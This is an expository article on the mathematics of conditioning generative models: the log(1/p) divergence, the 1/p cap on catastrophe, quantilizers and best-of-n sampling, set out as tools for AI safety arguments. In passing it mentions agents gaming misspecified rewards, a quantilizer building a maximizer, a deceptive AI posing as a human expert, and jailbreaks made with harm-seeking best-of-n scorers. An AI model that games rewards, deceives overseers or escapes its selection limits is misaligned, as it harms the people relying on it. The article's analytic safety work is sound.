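# What conditioning a generative model costs: the log(1/p) divergence and the 1/p cap on catastrophe

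## The two bounds and how they are derived

A generative model produces outputs at random, such as passages of text, images or protein structures. When run many times on the same input, it produces some outputs often and others rarely, and only those frequencies matter for the questions treated here. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) treats image models, protein models and language models as distributions to sample from, which an engineer may want to shift. P denotes the distribution before any shift, called the base distribution, and P(x) denotes the probability of an output x under P.

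Let E be an event, meaning a set of outputs with some property, such as programs that pass their tests. Conditioning a model on E removes every output outside E and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. The result is the conditional distribution P(.|E). The probability p = P(E) is how often the base model produces an output in E without conditioning.

Rejection sampling carries out this conditioning in practice. It draws outputs from the model, discarding each one that lies outside E, until one lies in E. The accepted output has exactly the distribution P(.|E), and the procedure takes 1/p draws on average. Conditioning therefore requires no training or access to the model's internals, only a way to check whether an output lies in E and enough time to keep drawing.

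Researchers in AI safety keep coming back to this operation because many of their arguments have the same shape. They start from a model whose ordinary behaviour seems tolerable, perhaps because it imitates people, and then select among its outputs for something useful. The obvious worry is that the useful outputs are disproportionately the dangerous ones. Two facts put a limit on that worry:

- Conditioning on an event of probability p moves the distribution exactly log(1/p) from where it was, in KL divergence, the usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another.
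- Conditioning makes no outcome, and no set of outcomes, more than 1/p times as probable as it was before.

To check each result below, suppose a model writes one of 1,000 equally likely drafts. Ten of them solve the user's task. Two of the 1,000 are harmful, and one of those two also solves the task. Let E be the event that the draft solves the task, so p = 10/1,000 = 0.01. Let C, for catastrophe, be any set of outcomes that a safety argument must keep improbable. Here C is the two harmful drafts, and its base probability is q = 2/1,000 = 0.002.

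### Deriving the divergence and the cap

Both proofs start from the probability ratio Q(x)/P(x), the factor by which a new distribution Q raises or lowers the probability of an outcome x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes the logarithm of this ratio and averages it over outcomes drawn from Q:

D(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) log( Q(x)/P(x) )

The divergence is zero when Q and P are the same distribution and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. When an observer sees a single output and has to guess whether it came from Q or P, the log ratio is the weight of evidence that the output provides for Q. D(Q||P) is the average of this weight over outputs drawn from Q.

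Now let Q be P(.|E). Every output in E had probability P(x) and now has P(x)/p, so its ratio is 1/p. It's the same 1/p for every one of them. Outputs outside E have ratio zero, but the conditioned model never produces them, so they don't enter the average. The average of a constant is the constant, and therefore

D(P(.|E)||P) = log(1/p).

In the example, conditioning raises the probability of each of the ten drafts that solve the problem from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The ratio is 100, so the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.61 nats. An observer who sees any of these drafts should multiply by 100 the odds that the model was conditioned.

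The divergence is log(1/p) only when the conditioned model comes first, as in D(P(.|E)||P), so that it supplies the samples. With the base distribution first, D(P||P(.|E)) is infinite whenever p is below 1, because the base model sometimes produces outputs to which the conditioned model gives zero probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) emphasizes this asymmetry. It studies training in which an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, and it calls P(.|E) the filtered model. Any policy that leaves some probability on wrong answers has an infinite divergence from the filtered model, however close the two are in practice.

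The cap is even quicker. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(C|E) = P(C and E)/p ≤ P(C)/p,

since "C and E" can't be more probable than C. That's the whole proof. In the example the cap is 0.2% × 100 = 20%, while the true figure is 10%, because one of the ten solving drafts is harmful.

Rejection sampling gives a more concrete derivation of the same inequality. The procedure draws 100 drafts on average to get one that passes, and each draw has a 0.2% chance of being harmful, so a run contains 0.2 harmful drafts on average, including discarded ones. The final draft can be harmful only if the run contains at least one harmful draft, and the probability of that is at most the average number of them, 0.2. In general, a run averages 1/p drafts, so selection can raise the base model's probability of harm by at most a factor of 1/p.

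The cap is useful for safety arguments because it requires only the base probability of catastrophe, q, and the probability of the event, p, not how the two overlap. But once p falls to q or below, the cap is 1 or more and therefore vacuous. If only two drafts in 1,000 solved the task, the cap on harm would be 0.2% × 500 = 100%. Harm could indeed be certain in that case, since the two solving drafts might be the two harmful ones.

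Someone who does know something about the overlap can do better. Dividing the conditional probability by P(C) gives

P(C|E)/P(C) = P(E|C)/P(E),

which is Bayes' theorem with the terms moved around. The right-hand side is a kind of Bayes factor: how much more often catastrophic outputs satisfy the event than outputs in general do. (Statisticians usually put P(E|not C) in the denominator. The two versions nearly agree as long as catastrophe stays rare after conditioning.) Harmful drafts solve the task half the time and drafts in general 1% of the time, so the risk goes up by a factor of 50, from 0.2% to 10%. If both harmful drafts solved the task, the factor would be the full 100 and the cap would hold with equality. If neither did, conditioning would remove the risk altogether.

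The risk reaches the cap when catastrophe guarantees the event, and falls to zero when the two exclude each other. Conditioning leaves the risk unchanged when P(E|C) = P(E). A filter that screens for harm is meant to make P(E|C) much lower than P(E). Selection for competence may make it much higher, if harmful plans tend to be effective. We can't distinguish these cases from p alone.

The bound on the divergence is the logarithm of the bound on the ratio, so the divergence can seem small even when the ratio is allowed to be very large. Conditioning on an event of probability one in a million gives a divergence of 13.8 nats, only three times that in the example, but the cap on the ratio is a million.

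### Conditioning is the cheapest way to make an event certain

There are many distributions under which the model always solves the task. It could produce the same solving draft every time, or alternate between two of them. Conditioning stands out among these because it moves the model least. Take any Q with Q(E) = 1. For an output in E,

Q(x)/P(x) = Q(x)/P(x|E) × 1/p,

because P(x) = p × P(x|E) there. Taking logarithms and averaging over Q gives

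D(Q||P) = D(Q||P(.|E)) + log(1/p).

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when Q is P(.|E). Any Q that makes E certain therefore has a divergence of at least log(1/p) from P, and only conditioning achieves this minimum. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves the result in this form as part of an account of why reinforcement learning makes language models forget less than supervised fine-tuning does. Its lemma is that rejection sampling from a model produces the distribution closest to that model among those that earn full reward.

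The identity also gives the divergence of other models that meet the requirement. A model that always writes the same solving draft has a divergence of ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats, of which 4.61 come from solving the task and 2.30 (ln 10) from ignoring the other nine solutions. If that draft happens to be the harmful one, the probability of harm rises from 0.2% to 100%, far past the 20% cap, although the model satisfies the same requirement. The cap is guaranteed only for conditioning, not for every way of meeting the requirement. As Dymetman observes, a reward for correct answers alone can't distinguish these models, since they all receive the maximum reward. Unlike the model that always writes one draft, the filtered model keeps the relative probabilities that the base model gave to the correct answers.

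Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, runs the minimality result backwards. Large deviation theory studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink, and if log(1/p) is the least divergence that makes E certain, then any lower bound on that divergence is an upper bound on p. The method works especially well when an output consists of many independent parts. In that case the divergences of the separate parts, added up, come to no more than the divergence of the whole. Take 100 flips of a fair coin and condition on at least 70 heads. Each coin must now have at least a 70% chance of heads, which costs 0.082 nats per coin and 8.2 nats in total, so the event has a probability of at most about 1 in 3,700. (The true figure is nearer 1 in 25,000.)

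The same inequality also limits how much conditioning can change any one part. For an event of probability 1/100, the shifts of the 100 coins add up to at most 4.61 nats. Making one fair coin certain takes ln 2 = 0.69 nats, so the event can fix at most six of them. The inequality can fail for the words in a text, because a language model chooses each word based on the earlier ones, so the words aren't independent. For example, if all 100 coins always land the same way up, fixing one fixes them all, and the divergence for all 100 together is still 0.69 nats.

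Often nobody needs E to be certain, only more probable. Suppose the target is a probability h, somewhere between p and 1. Splitting the divergence according to whether the output falls in E gives

D(Q||P) = h log(h/p) + (1 − h) log((1 − h)/(1 − p)) + two further terms,

where the further terms measure how far Q has rearranged the probabilities inside E and outside it. Neither can be negative. The cheapest Q therefore leaves the proportions alone on both sides, multiplying every probability inside E by h/p and every probability outside it by (1 − h)/(1 − p). What remains is the divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability h and one with probability p. Dymetman derives this formula for the binary checker and notes that the cost rises steadily with h until it reaches log(1/p) at certainty. For the 1,000 drafts it works out as follows, with the last two columns describing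 the cheapest distribution that reaches the target.

| Target probability of solving (h) | Least cost in nats | Largest probability ratio | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (base model) | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.14 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 1.61 | 50 | 5.1% |
| 90% | 3.82 | 90 | 9.0% |
| 100% (conditioning) | 4.61 | 100 | 10% |

In the 50% row, the solving drafts are 50 times as likely as before, but the divergence is only 1.61 nats. Under conditioning, exponentiating the divergence gives the largest ratio of new to old probability. Here it gives only about 5, because half of the samples come from outside E, where the ratio is about one half. These samples lower the average log ratio without changing the largest ratio.

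Smith and colleagues aim for the same minimum by fine-tuning, though a training method may not get near it. They treat full conditioning as the limit where the target probability h goes to 1. Their simplest test takes a model with two clusters of outputs and raises the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.8. By the formula, this requires a divergence of at least 0.19 nats, compared with 0.69 for making that cluster certain. They then made the favoured cluster progressively rarer in the base model while keeping the target at 0.8. Down to a base probability of about 1 in 1,000, their two algorithms closed most of the gap to the target without moving the model much further than the theoretical minimum, even though most batches of 100 samples from the base model contained no examples from that cluster. Performance got worse at lower base probabilities, though Smith and colleagues suspect that larger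 batches would help.

### Why every Rényi divergence gives the same answer

KL divergence is one member of a family that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced. The members differ in how much weight they give to large ratios, and a number α, the order, sets that weight:

D_α(Q||P) = 1/(α − 1) × log of the average, over x drawn from Q, of ( Q(x)/P(x) )^(α − 1)

The formula is undefined at α = 1, but its values approach the KL divergence as α approaches 1 from either side, so mathematicians define the divergence of order 1 as the KL divergence. As α grows, the largest probability ratios increasingly dominate the average, and as α goes to infinity the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. This limit is called the max-divergence. Capping the ratio at 1/p is therefore equivalent to capping the max-divergence at log(1/p).

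van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, a reference article on the family, give conditioning as their very first example, because something unusual happens there. The ratio is 1/p for every output that the conditioned model can produce. Its power is then (1/p)^(α − 1) for every such output, and so is the average of that power. The logarithm brings the exponent down, the factor 1/(α − 1) cancels it, and log(1/p) is left, whatever the order. For the solving drafts, the divergences of order one half, 1, 2 and infinity are all 4.61 nats.

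Order 2 has a close relative that turns up often in statistics, the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(Q||P) = Σ (Q(x) − P(x))²/P(x)

The chi-squared divergence is also the variance of the probability ratio when the outputs come from the base model. Since D_2 = log(1 + χ²), it equals 1/p − 1 for conditioning, or 99 in the example. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the probability of C can rise by at most the square root of χ² × q(1 − q), which is 44.5 percentage points here. This bound is much weaker than the ratio cap, which directly limits the probability of C to 20%.

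For a general change of distribution, the divergence depends on its order. Van Erven and Harremoës show that it never decreases as the order goes up and often strictly increases, so the max-divergence is the largest in the family. Conditioning is the only case in which the KL divergence and the max-divergence are equal and finite. The KL divergence is the average of the log ratio over samples from Q, and the max-divergence is its maximum. The average equals the maximum only if the ratio is constant, which means Q is a constant multiple of P wherever Q is positive. Q is then P conditioned on that set of outputs.

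It also follows that if the KL divergence is D nats, the largest ratio of Q to P for any single outcome is at least e^D. Conditioning attains this minimum, while other ways of changing a model give a larger maximum ratio at the same divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) collects bounds for keeping the best of a fixed number of samples, and these differ from one divergence to the next. A KL budget, which limits only D(Q||P), puts no limit on the ratio for a single outcome.

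The difference matters for design. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* (jessicata, 2016), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers an agent that picks a distribution over actions to score well while staying close, in Rényi divergence, to a base distribution that imitates a human. With infinite order, the agent avoids making any action much more likely than the imitator would, but with any finite order it may do so for some actions. The post's example is a Sudoku that both a human and an AI can solve, although the AI can't solve it in the human's way. An imitation of the human will then rarely produce a correct grid, and neither will an agent under the infinite-order penalty unless the penalty is very weak. An agent under a finite-order penalty may well solve the puzzle, but there is little assurance that it does so as a person would.

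### When the output does not settle the event

The proof that conditioning produces a divergence of exactly log(1/p) assumes that E is a set of outputs, so that the output alone determines whether E occurred. Many interesting events don't satisfy this assumption. Whether a user was satisfied depends on the user as well as the answer, and an inconsistent grader may pass a draft one day and fail the same draft the next.

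To handle this, let P be the joint distribution of the output and everything else that helps decide E, such as the grader's mood. Conditioning P on E produces a divergence from P of exactly log(1/p), by the same proof as before. But a safety argument is often about the outputs alone, and their distribution may have moved less. Van Erven and Harremoës prove the data-processing inequality for every order of the Rényi family: putting two distributions through the same process, random or not, never increases the divergence between them. Keeping only the output is such a process, so the divergence between the output distributions with and without conditioning is at most log(1/p).

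The exact amount is easy to find as well. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio for an output x is now P(E|x)/p, where P(E|x) is the chance that this particular output leads to E. That chance is at most 1, so the ratio is still at most 1/p. Averaging the logarithm gives

D = log(1/p) − (the average of log(1/P(E|x)) over outputs from the conditioned model).

The subtracted term is zero when every output that can lead to E is certain to do so, which is the case treated so far. At the other extreme, suppose a grader ignores the drafts and passes 1% of them at random. Then p is still 0.01 and the joint distribution still shifts by 4.61 nats, but the distribution of drafts doesn't change, because the whole shift is in the grader's random decisions.

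The 1/p cap holds unchanged. Its proof used only the fact that "C and E" is no more probable than C, which is true of any two events, including those that happen long after the output has left the model. But the cap may be looser than it looks. Suppose the grader passes each of the ten solving drafts with probability 90% and each of the 990 others, by mistake, with probability 1%. The chance that a random draft passes is then 1.89%, so the ceiling on the divergence is ln(1/0.0189) = 3.97 nats and the cap on harm is 10.6%. The actual divergence is only 1.51 nats, and 4.8% of the drafts that pass are harmful. Most of the gap comes from the grader's mistakes, because there are so many non-solving drafts that they make up about 52% of those that pass.

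## Quantilizers: a safety proposal built on the ratio cap

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed a kind of agent she called a quantilizer. It was meant as an alternative to the maximizer, the usual model of an ideal agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected score. Maximizing goes wrong when the score leaves out something the designers care about, because the top-scoring action may be the one that best exploits the omission. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

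A quantilizer also uses a score, but it starts from a base distribution that its designers trust, such as the actions a person would likely take. It ranks these actions by score and picks one at random from the top fraction. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calls this fraction the leniency, written here as L.

The leniency L measures probability, not the number of actions. At a leniency of 1%, the quantilizer considers only the highest-scoring actions that together have a base probability of 1%, and picks among them in proportion to their base probabilities. This is conditioning on a high score, with L as p. At a leniency of 100%, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As the leniency shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that have some base probability.

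When the cutoff falls in the middle of an action, the divergence is less than log(1/L), though the cap of 1/L still holds. Suppose three actions have base probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, from best to worst, and the leniency is 20%. The best action fills only half of the top 20%, so the quantilizer takes it half the time and the second action the other half. The first action's ratio is 5, which is 1/L, but the second's is only 1.67. The divergence is therefore 1.06 nats, compared with a log(1/L) of 1.61. As with the inconsistent grader, it is lower because the action alone doesn't determine whether the event occurred.

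### Why the cost guarantee needs the ratio cap

Taylor's safety argument concerns costs that the score doesn't measure. A cost function assigns each action a non-negative number for the harm it does. Nobody knows the true cost function, so she asks for a guarantee that, under every such function, the agent's expected cost is at most 1/L times that of the base distribution, where L is the leniency. According to MIRI's summary, a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of its base distribution with a leniency of 10%, and at most 100 times with a leniency of 1%.

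This guarantee is equivalent to the ratio cap. Write Q for the agent's distribution over actions and c for the cost. In one direction, assume that Q(a) ≤ P(a)/L for every action a. Multiplying both sides by c(a), which is never negative, and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/L) × Σ P(a) c(a),

which is the cost guarantee. In the other direction, suppose the cap fails for some action, so that Q(a*) > P(a*)/L. Consider the cost function that charges 1 for a* and nothing for anything else. The expected cost is then P(a*) under the base distribution and Q(a*) under the agent's, which is more than 1/L times as much, so the guarantee fails too.

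If the cost function is 1 for every action in C and 0 for all others, the guarantee reduces to the cap on the probability of catastrophe. So an agent that satisfies the guarantee for each single action also satisfies it for every set of actions and for harms of any size.

A limit on KL divergence can't replace the cap in this argument. If one of the 1,000 drafts gets 10% of the probability and the others keep their relative proportions, the divergence from the base model is only 0.37 nats. But if that draft accounts for all the cost, the expected cost is multiplied by 100. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a leniency of about 69% and can multiply the expected cost by at most 1.44.

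### Why a quantilizer is the best agent under the cap

Of all the distributions that satisfy the cap, including the base distribution itself, the quantilizer has the highest expected score. To maximize the expected score, we give each action probability P(a)/L, the most the cap allows, starting with the highest-scoring action and stopping when the probabilities sum to one. At that point the actions used have a total base probability of L, so the result is the quantilizer. Any other distribution under the cap could move some probability from a lower-scoring action to a higher-scoring one, which never lowers the expected score.

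Taylor also derives the quantilizer from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimize for it. Suppose an action's true value is its score minus some hidden harm, and the hidden harm averages at most k under the base distribution. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest ratio, and the expected harm is k times that ratio. For any given limit on the ratio, a quantilizer gets the best score, so the agent with the best guaranteed value is a quantilizer with some level of leniency. If even that guarantee is negative, the agent should do nothing.

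Suppose scores under the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the hidden cost averages at most half a point.

| Leniency | Average score | Worst hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 50% | 75 | 1 | 74 |
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.1% | 99.95 | 500 | about −400 |

The best leniency is 10%. At 1% the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation, but an operator who watches only the score sees it rise from 95 to 99.5. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, warns that lowering the leniency seems to improve performance while it raises the risk, until the system fails, which may happen suddenly.

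Choosing the leniency requires an estimate of k, and nobody can calculate k from the scores. If k were actually 5 points instead of half a point, the guarantee at a leniency of 10% would fall to 45, the same as for imitation. *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes deriving the leniency from a generalization bound, a limit on how far a learned score can be off on average. *MONA* (2025), a paper on stopping agents from gaming their rewards over many steps, lists quantilization among the alternative methods, with the shortcoming that it's hard to assess what counts as good enough.

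### Which penalty leads to a quantilizer

Taylor also wrote the 2016 post on Rényi divergence, under the name jessicata. The agent in that post maximizes its expected score minus γ times the divergence, and the order of the divergence determines the form of the best agent.

At order 1, where the penalty is the KL divergence, the best distribution multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the score:

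Q*(x) = P(x) e^(s(x)/γ) / Z,

where s(x) is the score and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. For any Q, the agent's objective equals γ log Z − γ D(Q||Q*), and the second term vanishes only when Q is Q*.

At infinite order, the penalty depends only on the largest ratio. If that ratio is held at 1/L, the penalty is constant, so the agent does best by maximizing its score under the cap, which makes it a quantilizer. Orders between 1 and infinity give intermediate behavior. In a comment under the post, orthonormal points out that a penalty of order zero barely restrains the agent, because it can avoid the penalty by putting nearly all its probability on the top-scoring action and a tiny probability on every other action.

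With the evenly spread scores and γ = 5, both agents score about 95 on average. The KL agent does this with the smallest possible KL divergence, 2.00 nats, but makes the best outputs 20 times as likely as before. The max-divergence agent is a quantilizer with a leniency of 10%. Its KL divergence is 2.30 nats, but it makes no output more than 10 times as likely as before, which is the lowest cap that allows this average.

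Suppose the scorer mistakenly gives one of 1,000 drafts a score of 200. The KL agent writes that draft almost every time, because the exponential of its score outweighs everything else. A quantilizer with a fixed leniency of 10% writes it 1% of the time. Under the max-divergence penalty, however, the leniency depends on γ, the base distribution and the scores. Here the agent does best by shrinking its leniency to 1 in 1,000 and writing the faulty draft every time. Designers who want Taylor's guarantee therefore have to fix the leniency itself, not just the weight of the penalty.

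Replacing scores with ranks is another way to solve the same problem. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) presents a training method for language models that keeps the KL penalty but rewards each output according to its rank among the base model's outputs, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training raises the probability of only the top 23% of outputs; with 0.01 it's the top 5%, and with 0.001 the top 1%. Because ranks are spread evenly, the formula for Q* also caps the ratio at about 1 divided by the penalty weight, or 10, 100 and 1,000 for these three weights. The exact optimum is therefore a kind of quantilizer with a gradual cutoff, although a trained model may not reach it.

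*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites Taylor but uses the KL penalty on raw scores. It studies agents that maximize an imperfect reward for outcomes. Under its assumptions, making such a reward safe for a very capable agent would require an impractical amount of information about what people want. The paper also proves that some combination of reward and KL penalty strength lets the agent do better than the best policy chosen without knowing what people want, however little information the designers can supply. The theorem doesn't specify that strength, so the same problem of choosing it remains. It also concerns average value, so it doesn't cap the probability of any particular catastrophe.

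### Repeated choices multiply the cap

The guarantee so far covers a single decision. Taylor illustrates what happens with two decisions using a pair of identical games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and gains that amount. The base distribution is uniform over that range, and the leniency is 12.5%.

The agent could rank pairs of numbers by their sum and sample from the top eighth, which consists of all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Or it could sample from the top eighth of each game separately, so that both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1. Suppose all the hidden cost lies on pairs in which both numbers are in that range. The base distribution picks such a pair 1 time in 64. The agent that ranks pairs picks one 1 time in 8, which multiplies the expected cost by 8, as the cap allows. The agent that treats each game separately picks one every time, which multiplies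 the expected cost by 64.

The agent that decides separately has a larger cap and earns more on average, 1.875 against 1.67. But an agent that ranked pairs with a leniency of 1/64 would have the same cap of 64 and earn slightly more, about 1.88.

Over T decisions, each with a leniency of L, the cap on the ratio grows to (1/L)^T, while the cap on the divergence grows only to T log(1/L). Twenty decisions at a leniency of 50% allow a ratio of about a million. To keep the ratio for 100 decisions down to 10, each decision would need a leniency of about 97.7%, which is hardly any selection.

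The guarantee is much stronger if costs add up across decisions. Each decision's expected cost is then at most 1/L times its base cost, so the total is at most 1/L times the base total, however many decisions there are. Suppose a catastrophe can only come from a single bad action, which the base distribution takes one time in a million. At a leniency of 1%, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000 per decision and at most 1% over 100 decisions, which is still only 100 times the base risk.

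But Taylor warns against assuming that costs are additive, using a contrived example. An AI buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the two are equally likely under the base distribution. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. Suppose the AI's trades spell out the source code of a dangerous AI. Each trade is at most twice as likely as before, so if costs are additive, the AI is at most twice as costly as random trading. But the whole sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely as before. An agent that quantilized each trade independently wouldn't write the program, as Taylor notes, but a limit on additive costs would permit an agent that did.

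In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) tested a cap of this kind in simulation, on an agent that has to reach a goal within a time limit without touching a hazard. They ran a cautious base policy about 10,000 times and concluded with high confidence that its failure rate was at most 0.9%. They then allowed a faster policy to make any action at most α times as likely as the base policy did at each step. Episodes last up to 21 steps, so the bound on failure is 0.9% × α^21, which reaches 100% when α is about 1.25. A quantilizer that samples from the top 80% of the base policy's actions at each step has the same cap.

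The agent was far safer in practice than the bound guaranteed. For α between 1 and 1.25, upper estimates of the failure rate from 1,000 test episodes stayed near 2.5%, and for a policy trained under the cap, they stayed there even at an α of 100. But the gain was small in the range where the bound is useful. At an α of 1.12, where the bound is 10%, the average successful episode shortened from 14.0 steps to about 13.7. Cloete and colleagues had also already made the agent act ten times less often and reduced the maximum length of an episode from 100 steps to 21, to keep the exponent small.

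Building another agent is a single action that can lead to any number of further choices. An agent that only wants a good enough result might well build a maximizer to get it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will rarely do this if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. That follows from the cap, but the condition may fail if the people being imitated are programmers, who often write optimizers. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it modifies itself or builds a successor.

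### Hidden gains can break the guarantee

Taylor's proof requires a cost function that is never negative. This excludes actions that turn out better than their scores, and such actions may be common. Even ordinary actions could have very good or very bad long-run effects. These might cancel out under the base distribution, but a quantilizer might keep the bad effects and lose the good ones.

Carey works out what this does to the guarantee. In his setting, true performance is the score plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative, and the hidden reward averages at least −k in a set of human demonstrations. If no action has a hidden reward above some ceiling c, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected score minus

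k/L + c(1 − L)/L.

When c = 0, this is Taylor's guarantee. The second term can be large. Suppose the leniency is 10%, the 100 top-scoring drafts each have a hidden loss of 900 points, and the other 900 each have a hidden gain of 100. The hidden rewards average zero under the base distribution, so k is zero, but the quantilizer loses 900 points every time, which matches the formula's 9 × 100 = 900. Doubling all the hidden rewards would double the loss without changing the average, so without a ceiling on hidden gains the quantilizer has no guarantee.

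In that case, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee. Carey also considers the case where hidden losses have a limit but hidden gains do not. Depending on the numbers, either imitation or outright maximization then gives a guarantee at least as good as that of any quantilizer in between.

He tested the idea in three simulated environments where the agent's score differed from the true objective. The quantilizers were small neural networks trained to copy the top-scoring human demonstrations.

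| Environment | Demonstrations | Score given to the agent | True objective | Quantilizer against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR (a car between two hills) | 901 | Position to the right | Finish quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper-RR (a hopping robot) | 3,835 | Forward lean | Stay up and move forward | Much better at a leniency of 1%, about the same at higher ones |
| Video Pinball-RR (an Atari game) | 380 | Points in the game | Points, less a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

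Agents trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the score did so in all three environments but performed badly on the true objective. The Pinball agent, for instance, could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball. The quantilizers beat these agents in every environment, although no theorem implied that they would. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper-RR. The theory offered a guarantee only in Pinball, because the hidden reward there is never positive. The quantilizers did only somewhat well in that environment.

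These 2019 results are weak evidence about the theorem. A network that learns from a few hundred good demonstrations only approximates the top fraction of the base distribution, and the training does not keep its probability ratios below 1/L. Carey lists this approximation and the lack of access to the base distribution as sources of error that may undo the guarantee.

### Is a quantilizer any safer than the alternatives?

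One objection is that a quantilizer amounts to a maximizer with a limited output. According to this argument, a quantilizer with a leniency of 2^−n performs about as well as a perfect optimizer that has to write its strategy in n bits, give or take a fixed number of bits. A leniency of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits. Limiting an AI's output is an old idea, and anyone who considers it inadequate should consider quantilizers inadequate too.

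For the first half of the argument, suppose the base distribution writes programs at random and favors short ones, so that any n-bit program has a probability of about 2^−n. A quantilizer with leniency 2^−n then does at least as well as the best n-bit program, because that program has enough probability to fill the top 2^−n of the distribution. For the second half, imagine a long pseudo-random list of strategies from the base distribution. A strategy in the top 2^−n should appear within roughly the first 2^n entries, so its position takes about n bits to write down. An optimizer with n bits, plus a few to describe the list, can therefore do as well as that strategy.

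All of this concerns performance, and systems that perform equally well can differ in risk. The first half also depends on the base distribution being one of random programs. If the base distribution is human behaviour, a short program for something terrible may have a probability far below 2^−n, which lowers the cap on the quantilizer's risk. The optimizer has no such cap, because it always picks the best program that fits in n bits, even if that program is dangerous.

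Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises a different problem. He observes that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to train a generative model on human behaviour and condition it. A single sample from such a model is about as capable as a random good person, so it's very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry. Lowering the leniency gives access to rarer outputs, such as the work of an exceptional biologist on the best day of their life. But these also include the work of biologists more capable than any alive, whose inventions may be dangerous, and of a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. On this view, a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it's more powerful, so it offers little advantage.

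One commenter replies that quantilizers were meant to be safer than agents that aren't based on a generative model, not to make generative models safer, and only in cases where the base distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering. The commenter expects the trade-off between filtering and safety to matter less than the possibility that the base distribution is itself unsafe.

Jermyn's argument is also stronger about the cap than about the risk itself. Lowering the leniency raises the risk only if catastrophic outputs tend to score highly. The argument is most convincing for tasks where most successful plans are unsafe.

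He also objects to the computing power this takes. To quantilize with a leniency of L, his construction draws about 1/L samples and returns the best, so a thousand samples give only about ten bits of selection. He suspects that training a larger model for longer would be a better use of the computing power. The commenter suggests training a second model on the filtered outputs, which would avoid drawing all those samples each time. Returning the best of n samples also only approximates a quantilizer, because there's no fixed cutoff and a mediocre output can win when the other samples are worse.

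## Best-of-n sampling: a ratio of at most n for log n nats or less

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the base model, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. The scorer is usually a reward model, which is trained to predict which outputs people prefer. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which best-of-n sampling gave better results than reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence from the base model.

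Although best-of-n only approximates conditioning on a high score, it has similar bounds, with n in place of 1/p.

### Why the ratio is at most n

The procedure can return a catastrophic output only if at least one of the n draws is catastrophic. Since the draws are independent,

P(catastrophe) ≤ 1 − (1 − q)^n ≤ nq.

For a single output x, this means the probability ratio is at most n. Two of the 1,000 drafts in the running example are harmful, so the best of 100 is harmful at most 18.1% of the time. The simpler bound nq gives 20%, the same bound as for conditioning on an event of probability 1/100.

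Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove the cap another way. Drawing n outputs and returning one at random reproduces the base distribution, and each draw is selected with probability 1/n. Best-of-n selects any given draw with probability at most 1, which is n times as much. The argument doesn't depend on the scorer's quality, so the cap holds even for a broken or malicious scorer.

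The bound 1 − (1 − q)^n is exact when the scorer ranks every catastrophic output above all the others. An attacker may choose such a scorer on purpose. Beirami and colleagues point out that attackers use best-of-n to jailbreak models by scoring outputs for harmfulness. If the scorer instead ranks catastrophic outputs last, best-of-n returns one only when all n draws are catastrophic. With q = 0.2% and n = 2, that happens four times in a million.

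The number of draws can also be random. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes sampling a number from a Poisson distribution and adding one. The cap on the ratio is then the average number of draws, as it is for rejection sampling.

### The KL formula, and how it compares with conditioning

Suppose that scores vary continuously and no two outputs share one. Replace each score by its rank u, the fraction of base outputs that score lower, which is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which has probability u^n. Its density is therefore n u^(n−1). The base density is 1, so this is also the probability ratio for an output of rank u. The average of log u under the new density is −1/n, and hence

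D = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

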